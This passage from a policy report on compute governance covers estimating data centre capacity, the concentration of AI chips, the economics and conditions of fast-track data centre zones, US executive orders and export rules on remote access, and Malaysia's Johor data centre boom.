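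If the power estimate were off by a factor of 1.4, the H100 result would be somewhere between six and eleven days. This hardly matters to a regulator, because the site could still cross the threshold within a fortnight. Remote observation can give a reasonable upper limit on what a site could train, but it cannot show how the site has been used. This site could cross the threshold about 45 times a year, or never if its owner used it for something else.

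The table applies the same assumptions to the five largest sites in Epoch AI's data from late November and to the Inner Mongolia site described in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which belongs to Huawei. The power figures exclude cooling, and the last column assumes that every chip at a site works on the same training run.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100 equivalents | kW per H100 equivalent | Days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
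|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceX | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 0.84 | 2.0 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.27 | 3.5 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.81 | 2.8 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 0.88 | 3.8 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 0.83 | 3.8 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 2.10 | 36 |

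New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity, because Amazon uses its own chips there. Huawei's site needs about two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same capacity. A government that records only megawatts could therefore rank its sites' computing capacity in the wrong order. It would do better to ask for the type and number of chips as well.

### Where the compute is

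AI compute was concentrated before governments began designating zones for it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Europe has about 5 per cent, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project for the continent.

In an older dataset, based on individual clusters, the United States' share was about three-quarters and China's was 15 per cent in May 2025. The two datasets measure different things, so the lower Chinese figure in the newer data probably doesn't mean that China's share has fallen by a third. The cluster data, from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered only 10 to 20 per cent of global performance. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese cluster figures as lower bounds because information about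 the country's computing infrastructure is limited. Smuggling makes China's total more uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, which would be roughly a third of the country's total, but its range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Within the United States, Texas has 15 of the mapped sites, and Ohio and Virginia have seven each. The top five sites in the table account for 28 per cent of the IT power of all 99. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

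Ownership of compute is even more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A regulator with the legal power to question those five companies could learn about far more compute than one watching the five biggest campuses.

Outside the United States, someone who finds a data centre may still not be able to tell which company runs it. For *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries. They could not identify an operator for 53 per cent of the projects, which made up 36 per cent of the total investment. Their data end in 2024 and rely heavily on news reports, so local authorities may know more.

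### Who is using the chips, and for what?

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use to train and run models. SpaceX owns Colossus 1 in Memphis, for example, but Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of it and part of Colossus 2. Some arrangements have several layers. According to a report quoted in Epoch AI's cluster database, Oracle was expected to lease the Abilene cluster and sublease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. A satellite image would look the same whichever company was using the machines, and companies often keep these deals secret, sometimes under confidentiality agreements that also bind public officials.

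Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the main AI labs at Google and Meta) together had less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to things like cloud customers, smaller AI developers and recommender systems. The estimates are tentative, especially for Google and Meta, whose chips serve many purposes.

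The OpenAI estimate is firmer because the company disclosed the total power of the data centres it rents, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted the last figure into about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. These disclosures gave a better picture of OpenAI's total than anyone could get from photographs of the buildings, which suggests that requiring large users to report a few figures could be very useful.

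It's also hard to tell from outside whether chips are training a model or running one. Large training runs draw a lot of power for long periods, but so do climate simulations and other heavy computing. Ansari found no published study of how often an observer relying on power readings would mistake something else for AI training.

Cloud providers can identify workloads much better using their own records. They already log how many hours customers use each type of chip, how the chips are connected and how much data passes between them. Ansari cites classifiers that used signals like these, along with readings from the processors, to identify AI training correctly 95 per cent of the time. Those results came from cooperative settings and may not hold when a customer has reason to mislead the provider. Still, the results suggest that the useful evidence about workloads is inside the data centre.

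Running models may also be taking up a growing share of compute. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. This measures what the chips could do, including improvements in memory and communication between chips, and not how companies divided the chips' time between training and running models. If the share is rising, though, counting large training runs will cover less and less of what happens in a zone. Developers can also serve users from many separate sites, because each answer needs only a small part of a company's chips.

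### When one training run spans several sites

The 500-megawatt calculation assumes that a developer trains a model in one place. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) note that this was convenient for compute governance because it put the hardware for a training run in a single large cluster. They name GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models trained across more than one data centre, and suggest that a shortage of power was the likely motive. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), the paper on which their presentation is based, uses "distributed training" to mean a run that a central organisation coordinates across physically distant sites.

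One common way to train a model across several sites is to put a copy at each. Every copy learns from a different part of the data, and the sites regularly combine the results. This takes time and requires fast connections, but companies are getting better at it. NVIDIA reports 96 per cent scaling efficiency when it spread training across thousands of its chips in separate data centres, so the distance slowed training very little. According to NeuronFeed, Google DeepMind has since developed a method that needs less than one gigabit per second between eight data centres, compared with 198 for conventional training. In notes on training across clusters, Lockwood quotes Microsoft's Mark Russinovich, who considered this kind of training inevitable at the scale models were reaching.

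Splitting a training run across distant sites weakens oversight based on location more than it weakens remote observation. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concluded that a 10-gigawatt run would be technically feasible using spare capacity at 23 gas power plants, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The sites would average about 435 megawatts each, large enough for satellites to find easily, but an observer could see all 23 and still not know that they were training the same model.

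A zone authority would have the same problem. If three 500-megawatt campuses in different countries split a run of 10²⁶ FLOP equally, each would perform about 3.3 × 10²⁵. Accurate local records would still cover only a third of the run. The developer coordinating the run would know the total, so the developer has to be responsible for reporting it. A zone could still help by recording which other sites a data centre trains with, so that a regulator could check the developer's figure.

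### What would a zone add?

A fast-track zone does little to help outsiders find a very large data centre, because a gigawatt campus is conspicuous wherever a company builds it. Epoch AI's site database covered 13 American data centres when it launched in November 2025. A year later it covered 99 sites, including some in Malaysia and China, and hardly any of them were in fast-track zones.

Epoch AI acknowledges that data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of AI compute. Some of the 54 per cent missing from its database may be at larger sites, since the database also leaves out most facilities that opened before 2024 and covers America better than other countries. Still, a 100-megawatt site full of H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 40 days. A government that wants a complete picture probably needs a national reporting rule with a much lower threshold than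 the 500 megawatts Britain requires for a zone. Information from zones alone would also be biased, since it would come only from companies that wanted the privileges.

A zone could make the sites inside it easier to see by keeping all the permits for each site in one file. The documents for a campus can be spread across several authorities, and some local governments publish much less than others. Colossus 2 is in Tennessee, but TechSpot reports that xAI put gas turbines for it across the border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. Someone who looked only at the Tennessee permits would miss part of its power supply. With a single application portal, like the one the Centre for Future Generations proposes, officials could see the buildings, generators and grid connection together.

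Standard reporting would also clarify what developers' power figures mean. A developer's "500 megawatts" may mean the whole site or only the computers. If it means the whole site, and cooling and other overheads add 40 per cent to the computers' demand, only about 357 megawatts reach the computers. The 99 mapped sites together have 20.4 gigawatts of total power, of which 15.7 gigawatts is IT power. Average use is typically only 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, so reports need a third figure for the electricity a site actually consumes.

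The Centre for Future Generations would make data centres in its zones publish their water use, their plans for waste heat and their hourly carbon emissions. The hourly figures might help an analyst estimate how heavily a site was working, if the analyst also knew the source of its electricity. But none of these environmental measures would identify the chips or the customers. Thailand is planning a public dashboard, which could also be used to publish such information.

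A register could fill more of the gaps. At a minimum, it would need to list the type and number of chips, their owner, the operator, any customer renting a large share and any other sites used with the data centre to train models. Some of this is commercially sensitive, so a government might publish the capacity and keep customers' names confidential. Officials could compare the reported chips with the site's electricity use and satellite images, and a large discrepancy would justify an inspection. Outside observation is probably most useful as a cheap check on what companies report.

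A fast track could also make data centres harder to see. Analysts rely on the permit documents that companies file for each building, and governments want to simplify these documents. If the EU's proposed baseline permit required companies to file less than an ordinary permit does, the public could lose details such as the number of generators or the name of the owner. A government can avoid this by making companies report the same details when they move in and whenever they add chips.

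## How much can a government demand in exchange for speed?

A company will accept conditions such as reporting its chips and customers if complying costs less than what the government offers in return is worth. The most valuable thing a zone offers is time. Opening a 1-gigawatt AI campus six months sooner is probably worth about $3.5 billion to its owner, enough to pay for much heavier duties than any current zone imposes. But the government can demand that much only if the company has no other quick way to build, and the government loses some of its bargaining power once it issues the permit.

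### What six months is worth

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries, counting construction, chips, electricity, taxes and revenue over twelve years. In the United States, such a data centre is worth roughly $10 billion over its life. A six-month delay reduces that by $353 million, about as much as losing the usual state tax breaks ($338 million). Ten such data centres, or 1 gigawatt, would lose about $3.5 billion from the same delay.

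This loss is much smaller than the revenue from those six months. The modelled data centre earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, so 1 gigawatt would earn almost $12 billion in half a year. But a delay mostly postpones this revenue, and the company can usually put off its biggest expense, buying the chips. It loses the benefit of having the money sooner and the return on any capital it has already committed. A company that develops its own models may also lose some of its lead over competitors.

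A simpler calculation gives a lower figure, about $1.8 billion for opening six months sooner. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) puts the ordinary rent for a gigawatt of recent Nvidia chips at about $12 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a gigawatt costs about $8.5 billion a year, including a return on the capital. Six months would then bring in $6 billion and cost $4.25 billion. The result depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. If they last seven years, the yearly cost falls to $7 billion and six months is worth $2.5 billion. If they last only three, the cost rises to $13 billion a year, more than the rent, so the owner gains nothing by opening sooner.

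Companies that can deliver a large cluster within months charge far more. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give prices of up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year, at which a gigawatt would earn about $21 billion after costs in six months. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts to the industry, but some real contracts are on a similar scale. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that Anthropic's securities filing shows payments to SpaceX of about $3.1 billion a month once all the computing is available. But a company planning a campus today can't count on the shortage lasting until the campus opens.

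The table compares the three estimates with the cost of building the campus, which Epoch AI puts at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. The last column spreads each sum over the life of the building, using Epoch AI's rate of 13 per cent a year.

| How to value six months | Most the owner would pay | Share of building cost | Equivalent cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rent, minus costs | $1.8 billion | 4% | $0.2 billion |
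| Model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues | $3.5 billion | 8% | $0.5 billion |
| Scarce compute at premium rent, minus costs | $21 billion | 47% | $2.7 billion |

The middle estimate is the most useful because it covers the data centre's whole life. However, the study behind it calls its conclusions tentative, and multiplying its figures by ten for a 1-gigawatt campus is only approximate. The study also estimates that a full year's delay costs $543 million, which averages only about $270 million per half-year, or $2.7 billion for a gigawatt. The building cost is uncertain too. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives a range of $35 billion to $60 billion, so $3.5 billion is about 6 to 10 per cent of it.

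### What that would pay for

On the middle estimate, the owner could spend about $460 million a year on meeting conditions and still break even. If each extra employee costs $500,000 a year, including overheads, twenty people to keep a register of chips, check customers and answer inspectors' questions would cost $10 million a year, about 2 per cent of that amount. The owner could easily afford such duties, but might still object to them because it wanted to protect trade secrets or feared stricter rules later.

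Strong security would cost much more. The amount is hard to estimate, partly because AI data centres had no security standard of their own at the time of IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on interviews and other input from 21 experts. If security were the only condition, the company could spend up to $3.5 billion on it upfront, or 8 per cent of the building cost.

The most expensive duties may be ones that slow the machines down. A security measure that reduced the campus's output by 4 per cent would cost the owner $480 million a year at ordinary rent, which is more than the whole budget. A power to halt a dangerous training run would cost little unless officials used it often. If the whole campus stood idle for a month, the owner would lose $1 billion in rent, so a 10 per cent chance of this each year would cost $100 million a year on average. The real loss would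 probably be smaller, because the chips could do other work during the halt.

The developer renting the chips may have more to gain from an early opening than the data centre's owner. SemiAnalysis's simulations suggest that OpenAI or Anthropic could earn over $100 billion a year by selling access to its models from a single gigawatt. Even if that estimate is several times too high, the revenue would be much more than the rent. A government that wants to impose duties concerning AI models should therefore make the developer a party to the deal.

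### How alternatives lower the price

These sums assume that the company would have to wait the full six months if it refused the government's terms. If another site could save it three of those months, the zone would save it only three more, worth about $1.8 billion on Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figures.

Slow countries are at a particular disadvantage in this bargain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that an AI data centre takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States and 22 in the United Arab Emirates. A European country that cut its time from four years to two would only match them. It could demand little from a company that was free to build in Texas, though it could demand more from one that needed to be in Europe.

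A company can also avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating its own power, as xAI did in Memphis. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that by 2028 more than half of the data centres built in the United States each year will do this. If that is right, an early grid connection will be worth less to companies that can get gas turbines. But turbines are also scarce, and a permit that arrives six months early saves no time if the company is still waiting for its power equipment.

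Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that governments will have "significant flexibility" in these bargains if they can actually shorten approvals. They suggest fast tracks for projects that use clean energy, invest in the grid or make tax commitments. None of these conditions concerns the computing itself, but governments could use the same bargaining power to obtain oversight of it.

### Executive Order 14141

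The US government came closest to striking such a bargain in January 2025, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The Departments of Defense and Energy each had to look for at least three sites on their land that companies could lease for a "frontier AI data center". The order defined this as a data center that could develop a model roughly matching the best of its time, so the definition would have kept up with the technology, unlike a fixed FLOP threshold.

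Agencies would try to issue all the construction permits by the end of 2025, and the data centres would aim to run at full capacity by the end of 2027. In return, companies would pay a market rent, cover the agencies' costs and obtain enough new clean power to match their consumption hour by hour. They would also have to describe the training they planned to do before they won a site. The leases would then require them to:

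- follow standards for cyber, physical and supply chain security, which would also protect model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves;
- sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to help it evaluate models developed, run or stored at the site for national security and other significant risks;
- report investors in the site and in the models running there, and limit the involvement of any whom the departments considered a security risk;
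- help the government regularly assess what models developed there meant for national security.

The evaluation duty went well beyond anything in today's zones. It covered even models that a company only ran at the site, so a developer could not have avoided it by training elsewhere. But the order set no standard for models to meet and gave the institute no power to stop one it thought was dangerous. It also told departments to include these terms only as far as was consistent with their legal powers and the national interest, which left officials room to weaken them.

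President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, in a single sentence of Executive Order 14318. The new order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), kept the offer of federal land and added possible loans, grants and tax incentives, but dropped the duties concerning AI models. Construction under the old order was not due to begin until January 2026, so nobody learned whether a large developer would have kept to its terms. A signed lease would probably have outlasted the order, because it would have bound the government by contract as well as by policy.

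### Two versions of a Special Compute Zone

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, thought Biden's order offered companies too little help and required too little security. It proposed Special Compute Zones for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, about four times the IT power of Colossus 2. The federal government would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, to prioritise orders for turbines and transformers. It would also lend money for new power plants and shorten or waive environmental reviews.

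In exchange, the companies that build, operate and use these clusters would have to protect them against the most sophisticated attackers, including state-backed hackers. Intelligence agencies would help by testing the defences and screening staff. Fist explains in *Establishing Special Compute Zones* that companies don't do enough of this already because they are racing each other, and one that spends heavily on security risks falling behind. Faster construction would compensate for the expense. The argument fails if companies can build just as fast outside the zones without meeting the same security requirements.

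The European version, in the Centre for Future Generations' *AI data centres in Europe*, relies more on deadlines than on money. Authorities would have 90 days to check that an application was complete, alongside the 180-day limit for decisions. Most EU countries would have to create at least one zone, starting at 200 megawatts and able to grow to at least 500 by 2030.

The Centre based its three security tiers on a 1-to-5 scale from the research organisation RAND. The basic tier would protect most commercial AI against opportunistic attackers. The middle tier, for training large foundation models, corresponds to levels 2 and 3 and would protect against organised criminals and insiders. Only the highest tier, for uses such as defence and elections, would protect against hostile states. The European Commission would keep a list of critical workloads that need more than basic security and update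 it as threats change.

A developer training a frontier model in one of IFP's zones would therefore have to defend it against Chinese intelligence, while in a European zone the same model would normally need only the middle tier. The Centre expects costs to rise substantially with each tier, so its approach would save money, but it would also leave some of the most valuable models exposed to the attackers most likely to want them.

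### What these designs do for safety

All three designs concentrate on preventing theft. This helps safety somewhat, because rules about how a developer uses its model achieve little if someone else can copy the model and ignore the rules. But a secure data centre could still contain a dangerous model that nobody outside the company had tested. Of the three, only Biden's order included a duty to help the government test models.

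Some security measures could also help a safety regulator. The Centre's middle tier includes software that looks for unusual activity, and its highest tier limits uploads, so the operator would need to keep detailed records of what happened on its machines. The Centre also wants the EU to adopt chips whose approximate location can be verified, hoping the United States would then sell Europe more of these chips. A regulator could use the same technology to check a register of chips. However, the regulator would need a separate right to see the information, because the operator's security staff would have no reason to share it.

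Secrecy can also make oversight harder. IFP suggests using the protections for classified projects to keep environmental assessments from the public, so that opponents would find them harder to challenge in court. Researchers rely on similar documents to estimate how much computing a site can do, so a zone run this way could be very secure but unusually hard for outsiders to study.

The designers' preference for security over evaluations is understandable. Companies already want to protect their models, and intelligence agencies have expertise to offer them, whereas an evaluation might lead officials to ask a company to delay a profitable product. But the calculation above suggests that the bargain would still be affordable if it required an evaluation. Evaluators would need staff and some computing time, which should cost far less than defending 5 gigawatts of chips against a foreign intelligence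 service.

### Who has the upper hand after construction?

Once a company has its permit, the government can no longer offer to save it time, but the company also loses leverage as it builds, because moving elsewhere would mean abandoning what it has built. The economist Raymond Vernon called this loss of leverage the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), his book on American multinationals. Before it invested, a mining company could get generous terms from a foreign government that needed its money and skills. After it had dug the mine, it could not take the mine away, so the government could demand more.

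Vernon's argument favours a government that hosts data centres only if it still has some legal power over the site, and a one-off permit usually gives it very little. If the company complies with the original permit, the government may have to pass a new law or pay compensation before it can require the company to report training runs.

A data centre is also easier to move than a mine. Of the $44 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a gigawatt, about $30 billion goes on computing hardware and only $14 billion on the building, land and other equipment. IFP puts the useful life of AI chips at around four years, in a discussion of gas plants, which take much longer to pay for themselves. Each time the owner replaces its chips, it can install the new ones at another site with cheaper power or fewer conditions.

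Replacing the chips therefore gives both sides a chance to renegotiate. If a campus lasts twelve years, its owner will have to decide whether to stay after about four years and again after eight. Leaving would mean spending roughly $14 billion on a new building and perhaps losing a year during construction, so the owner would accept a lot to stay. The government can use this leverage only if new chips require its consent. Companies can usually swap servers inside an existing building without planning permission, so the original terms would have to require a review for any major upgrade.

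If companies expect the government to raise its demands after four years, they will insist on guarantees at the start or build somewhere more predictable. The government could help by stating in advance which terms it could change at a review, such as the security standard, and which it would leave alone.

Customers can leave much sooner than owners. SpaceX's original agreement with Anthropic allowed either company to leave with 90 days' notice after an initial period, and the terms filed in October prevent either from giving notice before January 2027. Even if a zone had bound SpaceX to a thirty-year lease, SpaceX's largest customer could leave within a year. Duties about a customer's models therefore need to be in the rental contract, and the owner has to include them in the contract with each new customer.

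### Permits, leases, licences and clawbacks

How a government writes a condition determines what it can do if the company breaks that condition. A clawback, for example, gives the government a right to recover money it has already paid.

| Form | What the government can withhold or recover later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One-off permit | Permission to expand, if the company needs it | The company already has what it wanted |
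| Lease of public land | Renewal, or the site itself after a serious breach | Eviction is too drastic for small breaches |
| Renewable licence | Permission to keep operating | Uncertainty about renewal makes finance more expensive |
| Grant or tax break with clawback | Money the company has received | The government must have given money |

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises US semiconductor factories, is a useful precedent for the last of these. According to IFP, applicants had to certify that they would obey export controls and would not expand certain advanced manufacturing in countries such as China. They also had to show how they would protect sensitive research and manufacturing processes. The Commerce Department can demand regular security reports, and it can recover the money or impose penalties if a company breaks the terms, which gives the company a financial reason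 to comply long after the factory has opened.

The US government has attached security requirements to infrastructure funding before. IFP notes that companies receiving federal smart grid grants under a 2009 programme had to implement comprehensive cybersecurity plans. Such precedents suggest that reporting and security conditions are legally and practically ordinary when the government is paying.

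A fast permit is different because the government can't take back the six months it saved the company. A government that offers only speed could ask for a bond, which the company would lose if it broke the terms. Even a $500 million bond would be a small part of what the company gained by opening sooner. Alternatively, the government could combine the permit with a continuing benefit, such as Britain's electricity discount, and withdraw that for a breach. The discount could be worth up to £80 million a year to a large site, which is enough to enforce a reporting duty but probably not to make a company give up a major customer.

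A renewable licence gives a government the strongest continuing control, but a company that might have to close its data centre after five years would find it hard to borrow $44 billion. A long lease with periodic reviews and graduated fines seems a better compromise. The company could be confident of keeping the site if it complied, and officials could fine it for minor breaches instead of evicting it.

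### Does automatic approval remove the chance to set conditions?

The published checklist that the Centre for Future Generations proposes would remove the chance to negotiate with each company, but it could still include duties about computing. This may help a nervous local authority, because every company would face the same terms and the authority would not have to bring up chip reporting with an investor it was trying to attract.

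As with the EU's baseline permit, officials would have to write the list before they knew which developers would come, and it could soon be out of date. They could reduce that risk by requiring developers to follow an outside standard as it changes, which Biden's order did for security.

The evidence that automatic approval works comes mainly from Spanish solar farms. The Centre reports that a 2022 decree simplified environmental assessments for projects that met certain criteria, and cites an estimate that the decree halved permitting times. This estimate supports the claim about speed, but doesn't show whether companies kept to the conditions. A solar farm also does much the same thing throughout its life, whereas a data centre's operator can change its chips, customers and workloads without altering the building.

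Officials couldn't check most conditions on computing at the permit stage, because the chips usually arrive near the end of construction. Security features that affect the building do belong on the initial checklist, because IAPS researchers found that they are simpler and cheaper to include from the start and that some can't be added later. Duties to report chips or allow model evaluations could wait for a second approval, which the company would need before switching on a large cluster.

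Approving construction and operation separately would let building start quickly while still allowing the government to refuse later. That second decision would give the government considerable leverage, because the company would already have paid for nearly everything. At Epoch AI's rates for recovering the cost of buildings and chips, leaving a finished gigawatt campus idle would waste about $750 million a month. Developers would accept that risk only if the government published the test for operating approval before they started building and promised a decision within a few weeks.

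## Can the country that supplies the chips set the rules in another country's zone?

The country that supplies the chips can set some of the rules. The United States decides which foreign data centres get advanced American AI chips, and since 19 November 2026 it has also restricted which customers those data centres may serve. The host government cannot waive these rules. But American officials can't inspect a data centre abroad unless the host government or the operator lets them in, and their rules barely address whether the models trained there are safe.

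The United States, which supplies the chips, tightened its terms for Malaysia after companies had started building there, but negotiated with the government of the United Arab Emirates before the main campus there had any chips.

### Three claims on the same building

Several governments can claim authority over one data centre. The host country can do so because the building is on its territory, and the operator's home country can do so because of the company's nationality. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, American authorities can demand data from an American cloud company even if the company stores it abroad.

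The third claim is based on the chips themselves. Under the foreign direct product rule, American export law covers many chips made outside the United States if the manufacturer relied on American technology or software. American law therefore still applies to an Nvidia processor made in Taiwan and installed in Malaysia, and to a later sale of that processor from one Malaysian company to another.

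| Basis of the claim | Who can make it | What it allows | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | The host country | Entering the site, cutting off power, setting terms for the operator | The host may not know who the customers are, or may not want to lose them |
| Operator's nationality | The operator's home country | Demanding records, ordering the company to drop a customer | Local law may forbid the company to obey |
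| Origin of the chips | Mostly the United States | Refusing chips or attaching terms to them | The owner already has the chips it needs for now |

The claim based on chips is the most contentious, because it lets one country regulate a sale abroad between two foreign companies. The Reagan administration tried something similar in 1982 to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France told their companies to fulfil the contracts anyway, and the administration lifted the restrictions within five months. A country that defied the chip rules today would risk losing its next shipment, and it would struggle to find a supplier as good as Nvidia.

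### How much foreign computing do American companies run?

Richardson and colleagues tried to estimate how widely the nationality claim applies. They asked an AI search tool the same question about "sovereign compute projects" in each of 193 countries, searched by hand where it found nothing clear, and reviewed every entry themselves. For each of the 775 projects in their final dataset, they looked for the company that ran the data centre or provided its cloud services. Few projects disclose their computing capacity, so the researchers used investment size as a proxy.

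American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these made up 48 per cent of the total investment. Among projects reported to involve AI, the American share of investment was 56 per cent. Domestic operators outside China had 11 per cent of the total, and Chinese companies had 5 per cent, most of it inside China. The study's figure for all foreign-operated investment is about 53 per cent, but this counts Chinese companies as foreign in China. Without those projects, it is about 49 per cent.

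Richardson and colleagues then estimated that the US government has some legal claim on about 76 per cent of the world's data centre capacity. About 54 per cent is in the United States, and American companies run roughly 48 per cent of the rest. The total is about 82 per cent using Epoch AI's more recent figures for AI chips alone, assuming American companies run 56 per cent of the computing outside the United States and China.

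These totals are approximate. American companies ran about three quarters of the investment for which the researchers could find an operator, so the true American share could be higher than 48 per cent. But the researchers began with a list of well-known operators that were mostly American or Chinese, so they may have been more likely to miss small local companies. Their search question probably also skewed the results towards projects that governments had publicised as national achievements. The data predate the announcement of the largest Gulf campuses.

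A legal claim also doesn't give the supplying country full control. Richardson and colleagues suggest that operators could keep records for a government and enforce its rules on AI developers, but expect that the US would usually have to negotiate this with the host country.

In 2024, the claim based on chips covered more AI projects than the one based on nationality. Every AI project in the dataset with information on its processors used American-designed ones, including those with no American operator.

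### The remote access rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could often rent one in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export control office, had held since 2009 that its rules did not cover computing power provided over the cloud. The law firm Wiley, which explains this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), considers the new rule a major narrowing of that position rather than a complete reversal.

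The rule restricts these rentals by controlling the hardware that goes into the data centre. It also covers rentals to a foreign subsidiary whose ultimate parent is in China. Suppliers can't avoid the rule by building the chips into foreign-made servers, because BIS doesn't exempt products for having only a small share of American content.

Data centres that already serve such customers are harder to control, since they may not need new hardware for a while. BIS has given them 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat should matter to most owners, because they will want to replace their chips within a few years, but it matters much less to any who plan to run their existing machines until they wear out. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier deployments are open to challenge.

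The separate licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries applies no matter who the customers are. American companies must file monthly reports to be exempt, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

Suppose an American company and a Malaysian one each want to install 10,000 chips on the same industrial estate. The exemption lets the American company's shipment go ahead as long as it is reported, while the Malaysian company's supplier has to apply for a licence that BIS may refuse. Over time, this should shift computing in the five countries towards American operators. The United States could then also claim jurisdiction over those data centres because their operators are American, and that claim would last after the chips had arrived.

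Host governments have a reason to help operators check their customers. Stan reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or additions to the Entity List, an American trade blacklist.

The terms could still change. The rule took effect as an interim measure, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

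The rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 760 H100s, which need just over 1 megawatt of power, including servers, networking and cooling. With Nvidia's newer GB200, about 300 processors and 0.7 megawatts would be enough.

A cluster of 760 H100s is tiny by the standards of frontier AI. A British AI Growth Zone has to support at least 500 times as much power. Executive Order 14110 required owners to report clusters only if they were at least about 130 times as fast. At 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, 760 H100s would need about a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶.

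The low threshold makes sense if the aim is to keep Chinese companies from renting chips. A company that wanted to train a large model could otherwise rent a few thousand chips from each of several unconnected data centres. But a low threshold also covers many customers who could never train a frontier model, and an operator has to investigate all of them.

### Johor: a boom built partly on Chinese demand

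Johor is the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. It had few large data centres in 2019, when Singapore paused approvals for new ones and developers began to look for land and power nearby. In 2023 Malaysia's national electricity company, Tenaga Nasional, introduced a fast track and promised to connect data centres in about a year instead of three or four. In January 2025, Malaysia and Singapore agreed to create a special economic zone across much of southern Johor, with tax breaks for AI and several other industries.

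Malaysia's official figures mostly cover the whole country. It has approved 117 data centre projects and attracted nearly US$100 billion in investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). By August 2026 the projects had approval for 12.3 gigawatts of electricity, and the government expected their peak demand to reach 8.39 gigawatts by 2030, according to The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026).

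Data centres used only 1,374 megawatts in August, about 11 per cent of the approved supply, according to The Star's *Data centres using just 58.5% of contracted power, says Fadillah* (2026). Most of the chips for these projects have presumably not arrived yet, so the United States has far more influence than it would if the projects were complete.

Some of the demand comes from China. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, announced a large expansion in Malaysia in 2024, including at its data centres in Johor. *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares tumble* (Latiff and Kok, 2026) reports that other Chinese companies have used data centres in the region to train AI models. The new rule won't affect all of this business equally. TikTok's recommendation system could fall under the exemption for commercial recommender systems, but a ByteDance language model would not.

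American officials have worried that smugglers might send chips from Malaysia on to China, and that Chinese companies might remotely use chips that stay in Malaysia. Malaysia addressed the first worry in 2025 by requiring permits to export high-performance American AI chips, but it had no comparable rule about remote use.

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, exposed that gap. The New York Times reported that its Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by the Malaysian company YTL (cited in Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). On 12 November Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said there were no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. He said that if it had bought the chips for use in its own data centres, "I cannot see what law" would apply (AsiaOne, 2026, *Malaysia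 weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*).

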